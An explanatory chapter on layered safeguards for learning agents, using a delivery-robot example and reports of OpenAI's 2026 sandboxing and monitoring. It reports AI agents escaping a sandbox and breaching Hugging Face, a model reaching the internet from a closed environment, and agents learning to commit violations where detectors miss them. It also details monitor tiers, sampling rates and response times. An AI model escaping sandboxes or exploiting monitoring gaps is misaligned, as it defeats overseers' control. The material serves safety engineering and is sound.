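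Waiting for several flags in a row can reduce false alarms. If each normal step has an independent 1% chance of a flag, three in a row will occur about once in a million steps, or roughly once every three and a half shifts. Waiting for the third flag adds only 0.2 seconds' delay. But false flags are rarely independent. A new reflection on the floor may trigger a flag on every step until the robot has passed it, and again on the next trip.

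### Stopping, falling back or asking

The simplest response to an alarm is to halt the agent, as DEXTER's alarm rule does. Stopping requires no further knowledge of the surroundings, but it has to be possible and safe. A lunar lander that switches off its engines mid-flight will crash. Stops also take time. If each lasts 10 seconds, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces enough stops to fill the whole shift.

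A fallback policy can do more than stop. One response Nasvytis and colleagues consider is for a self-driving car to park at the side of the road. UNISafe's fallback moves the arm towards familiar states and then lets the usual policy continue, so a false alarm may cause only a brief delay. However, the fallback comes from the same world model as the rest of the filter, so it may be as unreliable as the policy it replaces if the camera image is unlike anything in the recordings. UNISafe therefore checks the uncertainty of the fallback's action and halts the robot if that uncertainty is too high. It should then call a person.

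A person can tell a harmless glass lift from a loading dock, which a detector of unfamiliarity can't do, but people take time to respond. In the trial with the Spot robot, recovery took 11 seconds from the alert with the best alert system. At that speed, 14 false alarms would take about two and a half minutes of a shift, while 2,880 would take almost nine hours, which is longer than the shift.

Asking also helps because the person's answer can become a label. If the designers add recordings of the lift or the dock to the training data, the detector will stop raising alarms in that place. At the dock, the robot will then depend on the failure classifier to recognise the edge, so somebody must have marked the edge as unsafe.

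## Combining the safeguards and testing the result

Once somebody has marked the edge of the loading dock as unsafe, the delivery robot's designers can combine several safeguards. They can penalise falls, add the dock to the shield's map, train a safety critic on near misses, and use the detector of unfamiliar situations to help catch hazards they have overlooked. Engineers call this defence in depth, or layered safeguards, in which one layer can stop a harm that another misses. It works only if the layers miss different hazards and each leaves the next enough time to act.

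### What each safeguard needs

| Safeguard | What it must recognise | Who supplies that knowledge | When it acts | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or constraint | A violation that has happened | Designers, through sensors or labels | After the violation, by changing later behaviour | Missing labels, hazards that look like safe places, forgetting |
| Safety critic | Actions that tend to lead to a violation | Recorded violations | Before each action | Rare or new dangers, a threshold set too high |
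| Shield computed from a model | Actions that can lead to a listed unsafe state | Designers, through a map and a model of movement | Before each action, from the first trip | A hazard missing from the map, a wrong model |
| Human overseer | Danger that is still avoidable | The overseer | Just before the harm | Lapses of attention, slow reactions |
| Request to a mentor | A situation unlike earlier ones | The mentor, who knows a safe action | Before acting, if the agent can wait | A new danger that looks familiar, a late answer |
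| Detector of unfamiliar situations | Readings or predictions unlike the recordings | Recordings of normal operation | Once the readings or predictions look unusual | Familiar dangers, faults that leave readings normal |
| Fallback | Whether it can still succeed from here | Designers, or a learned model | After another layer objects | A late alarm, a place where stopping is dangerous |

Several of these safeguards depend on the same designers anticipating the hazards. If they never thought of loading docks, the map doesn't show any, no sensor labels a fall from one, and the critic has no examples to learn from.

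### From alarm to fallback to person

Suppose the robot reaches the dock for the first time, before anyone has marked it on the map. The shield allows the robot to drive on because the dock isn't mapped, and the safety critic gives a low estimate of danger because its inputs at the dock resemble those from open floor. The detector of unfamiliar situations is then the only safeguard that can still raise an alarm.

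The robot moves at 1 metre per second, makes 10 decisions a second and can slow down by 0.5 metres per second every second. Its camera detects the dock from 4 metres away. To reduce false alarms, the detector waits for three flags in a row. The fallback then needs 0.2 seconds to take over, and a person answers 11 seconds after the alarm, as in the trial with the Spot robot.

| Event | Time since the dock came into view | Distance to the edge |
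|---|---|---|
| The dock comes into view | 0 s | 4.0 m |
| The detector raises the alarm | 0.3 s | 3.7 m |
| The fallback starts to brake | 0.5 s | 3.5 m |
| The robot stands still | 2.5 s | 2.5 m |
| The person answers | 11.3 s | 2.5 m |

Because the fallback acts without waiting for the person, the slow answer costs only time.

Braking takes 1 metre and the handover to the fallback another 0.2 metres, so the alarm has to come within 2.8 seconds of the dock's appearance. The time-series detector in the lunar-lander test took 27 steps to detect enlarged movements. At 10 decisions a second, that would be 2.7 seconds, leaving a margin of 0.1 seconds.

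The robot's speed matters more than its detector. At 2 metres per second it needs all 4 metres to stop, so it would have to brake the instant the dock came into view, and any delay would take it over the edge. The designers could give the robot more time to brake by limiting its speed wherever it has no map.

An early error can use up the time that later layers need. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the effects of actions, gives the hypothetical case of a robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses track of the obstacle, so its model predicts a clear path. The planner, working correctly but from wrong information, chooses that path. By the time the error is discovered, the delay in carrying out commands may leave too little time to stop.

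### Failures that the layers share

In the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) argue for layering safeguards in general-purpose AI. They describe four layers: training that limits undesired behaviour, filters and guardrails in the finished product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to resist and recover from harm. They compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let harm through only where the holes line up. They also say that all current techniques are flawed and that important gaps remain in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use.

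Combining safeguards adds less protection if they tend to fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same conditions, that chance is 0.1, so the ten together protect less well than the single technique.

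Real layers are somewhere in between. Suppose the robot's shield, critic and detector each miss 10% of hazards. If their failures are independent, all three miss 0.1³ = 0.1% of hazards. Now suppose that 2% of hazards are invisible to all three, because all of them use the same camera and it can't see glass, and that each layer still misses 10% of the rest. Together they miss

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1%,

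which is 21 times as many. A fourth layer that uses the same camera and is just as accurate lowers this only to 2.01%. A poor layer that misses half of all hazards, but for reasons unrelated to the camera, lowers it to 1.05%. Dung and Mai draw the same lesson for research. They recommend that funders and researchers often favour a technique that fails in different conditions from the others, even if it fails more often.

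Testing the three layers separately won't show that they tend to miss the same hazards. Each layer misses 11.8% of hazards, so a designer who assumed independence would expect all three to miss only 0.118³ = 0.16% together. To find the actual rate, the designer has to present the same hazards to all three layers and count those that none of them catches. Out of 500 test hazards, independent layers would jointly miss about one, but these three would miss about ten.

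Layers can also fail together without a common blind spot, because some conditions are hard for all of them. If half the hazards occur at night, and each of three layers misses 1% of hazards by day and 19% by night, each layer misses 10% on average. If their misses are independent within day and within night, all three miss 0.5 × (0.01³ + 0.19³) = 0.34% of hazards, more than three times the 0.1% expected if their misses were independent overall.

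All these figures are based on the assumption that hazards arrive at random, so they are too optimistic if something searches for gaps in the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that sophisticated attackers get past the safeguards of language models about half the time within ten attempts. A safeguard that stops 93% of independent attempts would produce that result. An agent in training also makes many attempts, and it repeats those that earn reward, as the Road Runner agent did once it had found the corner that the Blocker misclassified. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past all three layers, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds.

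Dung and Mai examined how far the failures of methods for aligning AI systems with human intentions overlap. They considered seven techniques, including training on human feedback and debates between AI systems before a human judge, and seven conditions that might make them fail. Some conditions affect only one technique. Debate, for example, fails if persuading the judge of a falsehood is as easy as persuading them of the truth. Others affect many more techniques, such as a sudden jump in what AI systems can do or a developer's unwillingness to pay for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure conditions, though with notable variation. The analysis is theoretical, so it can suggest where failures may coincide but not how often they do.

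### Separate sensors, models and authority

Wang and colleagues warn about systems in which one model both predicts the future and chooses or scores actions. Shared representations and data lead to common-mode failure, in which a single fault disables several parts at once. UNISafe has this weakness because its failure classifier, uncertainty measure and fallback all rely on the same world model.

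A shared representation can also omit information needed for safety. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may lead to the same predicted reward yet differ in a variable that determines which actions are safe. For example, the delivery robot's model might learn to keep only the information in camera images that predicts parcel rewards. Whether the gate in front of the dock is open rarely affects those rewards, so the model may discard that detail. If it does, a safety critic that uses the compressed version instead of the image can't recover it, however many labels the critic is trained on.

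The designers can make the layers less alike in their sensors, models and authority. They could fit a downward-pointing distance sensor at the front of the robot and use a fixed rule, which needs no training data, to stop the robot if the floor drops by more than 5 centimetres. They could also wire the sensor straight to the brakes so that the policy can't overrule it. But if the sensor looks 0.3 metres ahead, it can stop the robot in time only at speeds up to about half a metre per second. At the usual 1 metre per second, the robot would still need the earlier warning from the camera.

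This independence is only partial, since every layer relies on the same brakes and a wet floor weakens all of them. Extra layers also use up the alarm budget. If any of three layers can stop the robot and each raises one false alarm per shift, the staff have to deal with three. The designers could require two of the three to agree before the robot stops, which removes most false alarms. But then a hazard gets through whenever at least two layers miss it. With a miss rate of 10% each, this happens for

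3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of hazards, compared with 0.1% if one objection is enough, and even that assumes independent failures.

### How one layer changes another

A shield changes which situations the robot experiences, and therefore the data for every component that learns behind it. Without a shield, 1,000 short trips give the safety critic 20 falls to learn from. If the shield prevents nine falls in ten, the critic gets only two. Those two show where the shield has gaps, but the critic learns nothing from the falls that the shield prevented, so it can't take over if the shield breaks down.

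The policy can also come to depend on the shield. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this with 880 agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. An ablation study removes one component of a system at a time to find out what each contributes. Here the component was a safety filter, a form of shield that the paper calls run-time assurance. The researchers compared four kinds of filter with no filter. Two switch to a backup controller when the agent is about to leave the safe region, and two change the agent's action as little as possible. The researchers also varied whether the agent was penalised when the filter stepped in and whether it learned what the corrected action was. They repeated each combination with ten random starting points and tested every finished policy 100 times, both with and without the filter.

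Their main conclusion is that training with a filter always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. The filters that most helped learning switched to a backup controller at the edge of a safe region that the designers had defined beforehand. A good filter didn't make up for a bad reward function.

In a more recent example, *Learning When to Act* (2026), agents choose a control signal and how long to wait before the next one, so a longer average wait at the same stability is better. When the experimenters removed both the filter and its associated penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a small drone. The deviation in the main position measure roughly doubled for the cart and tripled for the drone. The agents still had a reward for stability, but it evidently couldn't replace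 the filter and penalty. The test doesn't show which of the two mattered more, because they were removed together.

The same experiments show how one layer can hide the failure of another. In a variant where the pendulum agent could no longer choose its waiting time, the filter intervened on 80.6% of steps. Someone who checked only whether the pendulum stayed within its limits would have credited the agent with safety that the filter provided. Designers therefore need to record how often each layer intervenes, as well as how often harm occurs.

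### Penalising only what the detector catches

A penalty reduces the violations that someone detects, which may not be the same as reducing violations. Suppose the delivery robot must not drive fast in corridors where people walk. Fast driving earns it 2 extra points per trip, and a detected violation costs 10. In corridor A the detector notices 90% of violations, while in corridor B, where the light is poor, it notices 10%. Fast driving is then worth

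2 − 0.9 × 10 = −7 in corridor A, and
2 − 0.1 × 10 = +1 in corridor B.

At first the robot drives fast everywhere and makes 500 trips through each corridor. It commits 1,000 violations, of which the detector detects 500 (450 in A and 50 in B). After training, it drives slowly in A and fast in B. Detected violations fall by 90%, to 50, although the true number falls only by half. If the robot may choose its corridor, it will make all 1,000 trips through B. It will then commit as many violations as at the start, but the detector will detect only 100.

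This can happen even if the robot, like the Road Runner agent, has no information about the detector. A larger penalty can deter fast driving only if the detector detects at least some violations. The penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection, which is 2 / 0.1 = 20 points in corridor B.

The designers can protect themselves by keeping one detector out of training. A second camera in corridor B, whose results never affect the reward, would show that violations there haven't gone down, but the robot couldn't learn from what that camera records. OpenAI made a similar choice in guidelines for reinforcement learning that it published in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company advises developers to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments, but not to give automated graders access to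 a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't make that reasoning less reliable as evidence for monitors.

### OpenAI's safeguards after July 2026

OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train language models that run code and use other software. The models work in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what they can reach, much as a shield limits a robot. In July 2026, agents escaped their sandbox during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in that evaluation, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports, so there was no second layer to raise the alarm when the sandbox failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, concludes from the incident that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone.

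OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) names three safeguards. Security measures limit what a model can reach, alignment training makes harmful actions less likely, and monitoring detects those that still happen. According to the November post, OpenAI can't yet rely on a model's alignment during training, so it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring and keeps the model off the live internet. In deployment, the model gets wider access and OpenAI relies more on alignment and system-level controls. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, which tests them against deliberate searches for gaps instead of random faults.

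NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes four layers of monitoring, from screening that takes little compute to detailed investigation. Small classifiers look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity and are set to accept false alarms so that they miss less. A model then reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. Diario TI adds that, for sensitive work, a last stage compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records before a person is alerted. Those records come from outside the model, so they don't depend on the agent's own account.

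OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers didn't flag, which can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that the classifiers miss. If one of these occurs 100 times, the chance that at least one case reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If it occurs only once, the chance is 5%. Sampling therefore works for repeated misbehaviour but offers little protection against a single catastrophe. For the largest training runs, OpenAI skips the classifiers and sends all activity straight to the reviewer.

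Handover times matter here, as they do at the loading dock. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting something of concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, by November OpenAI could stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built a stop button into its project. If every step took as long as the targets allow, about an hour would pass between detection and stop, which would be soon enough to interrupt an attack that takes a day but not one that takes ten minutes.

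Under the September guidelines, a training run should also pause automatically if staff don't acknowledge an urgent alert in time, as IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports. If the person responsible is asleep or overloaded, the run is then delayed rather than continuing despite the alert.

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the model activity it monitors, though the share varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a run that uses 1,000 hours of computing to generate actions would need about 200 more for monitoring. Dung and Mai call such costs a safety tax, and list unwillingness to pay it as one of the conditions that can make many safety techniques fail at once. A single decision to save money could reduce monitoring at every stage.

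To test the new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the monitors switched on. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to step in, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The figures are OpenAI's own, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. The replay also used the same incident that led OpenAI to expand its monitoring, so its success is little evidence of how the monitors would handle a different kind of attack.

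OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that worked alone for long periods and took unwanted actions that the usual tests had not anticipated. Controls that judge one action at a time could allow every step of a sequence whose outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence, then replayed a small set of the earlier cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions but still missed some, all of which the company judged to be minor. OpenAI warns that a replayed model doesn't always repeat what it did the first time, so a replay with no unwanted actions may mean only that the model behaved differently.

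An incident in September is better evidence, because nobody had chosen it as a test. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. According to Diario TI, the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted the training of its most capable models for 11 days. The sandbox had failed again, but this time another safeguard detected the failure. This is a single case, and the published times again come from the company.

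### Testing on hazards kept out of training

The designers of the delivery robot can test how it handles unfamiliar hazards by leaving some out of its training. They might train it on stairwells and wet floors, and keep ramps, lift shafts and glass doors for the final test. They need to hold back whole kinds of hazard, because testing the robot on a stairwell in a different corridor would show only that it recognises stairwells.

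Testing the safeguards on a handful of kinds of hazard is not enough. If they would fail on one kind in ten, a test with ten randomly chosen kinds has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of finding no failure. It takes 29 kinds to bring that chance below 5%. Even then, the designers can only test hazards they have thought of, and the loading dock was dangerous because they hadn't thought of it.

Designers also cannot use a hazard to test how an agent copes with the unexpected once they have used that hazard to improve the agent. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into tests, and reports that improving the results on these tests made the model safer in use, which is a good reason to build them. But OpenAI also concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and combines tests before release with limited, monitored use.

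### Counting violations fairly

A single count of violations can make very different robots look alike. One robot may learn from a penalty, fall 120 times in training and never afterwards. Another may train behind a shield without falling, then fall 20 times in 1,000 trips once the company removes the shield. The designers need at least three counts: violations during training, violations by the finished robot with all its safeguards, and violations with each safeguard switched off in turn. They can make the last count in a simulator or with foam mats at the bottom of the stairs.

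Comparisons between methods need the same care. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to repeat published studies using the original code, they found three kinds of unequal treatment. Some studies gave only the safe learners an easier range of starting positions. Some let a run continue after a crash, so the ordinary learners also had to learn to recover from situations that would end the run in reality. Others tuned the new method's settings but left the ordinary learner at its defaults. When they removed these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. Many studies also reported only one training run, although results depend partly on chance.

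### Thirty thousand trips without a failure

Suppose the company wants to show that the finished robot fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trips in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this chance drops to 5% at n = 29,956. About 30,000 trips without a failure therefore support the claim at 95% confidence. A robot with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass this test at most one time in twenty. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trips needed is 3 divided by the failure rate.

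At 100 trips a day, one robot needs 300 days, and ten robots need 30. One failure raises the total required to about 47,400 trips. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the company would need about 3 million trips without a failure. A robot that only just meets the target and makes 100 trips a day still has a 97% chance of at least one failure in a year.

The calculation assumes that the trips are independent and typical of later ones. Ten robots passing the same closed stairwell door on the same quiet morning provide less evidence than ten independent trips would. Thirty thousand trips in the office don't show how safe the robot is in the warehouse, and if the designers retrain the policy halfway through, the earlier trips tested a different policy. A simulator can produce millions of trips overnight, but they include only the hazards that someone has programmed into it.

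Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates would shorten the test, but it underestimates failures when the layers share a blind spot. If the robot meets a hazard on one trip in 20 and three layers each miss 10% of hazards, independence gives a failure rate of 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000 trips. With the shared blind spot of 2%, the true rate is about 1 in 950. A test over 30,000 trips would show about 31 failures where the designers expected one or two. The designers could instead test the layers together on staged hazards. About 3,000 such hazards without a joint miss would support a joint miss rate below 0.1%, again assuming that the staged hazards resemble the real ones.

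### What a safety case has to argue

Test results need an argument that connects them to the decision to use the robot. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so that developers would have to explain why it is safe enough to train a system before they start. If a learner causes harm while it explores, the argument made before training is more important than the one made before deployment.

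In a safety case for the delivery robot, the designers would have to justify their list of unsafe states and explain how they looked for hazards that are not on it. They would have to show what each layer recognises and that the robot can still stop after the slowest acceptable alarm. To claim that three layers together miss 0.1% of hazards, they would have to test all three on the same hazards, because results from testing each layer separately don't support that figure. They would also have to show that the violation count didn't fall merely because the robot had started committing violations in places where the detector misses them.

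Somebody must also be able to reject the argument. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that several senior managers review the safety case for a training run, each with the power to veto it, and that the managers in charge of the run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. All these managers have authority separate from the training team's, but they work for the company that wants the run to go ahead, so they aren't independent of its interests. OpenAI says it is still working towards safety cases. It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that earlier evidence doesn't cover.

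The robot's designers face a smaller version of this difficulty whenever the company moves the robot to another warehouse. If the new floor is smoother, the robot needs more distance to brake, so the designers would have to measure that distance again and revise the part of the argument that depends on it before the first delivery.
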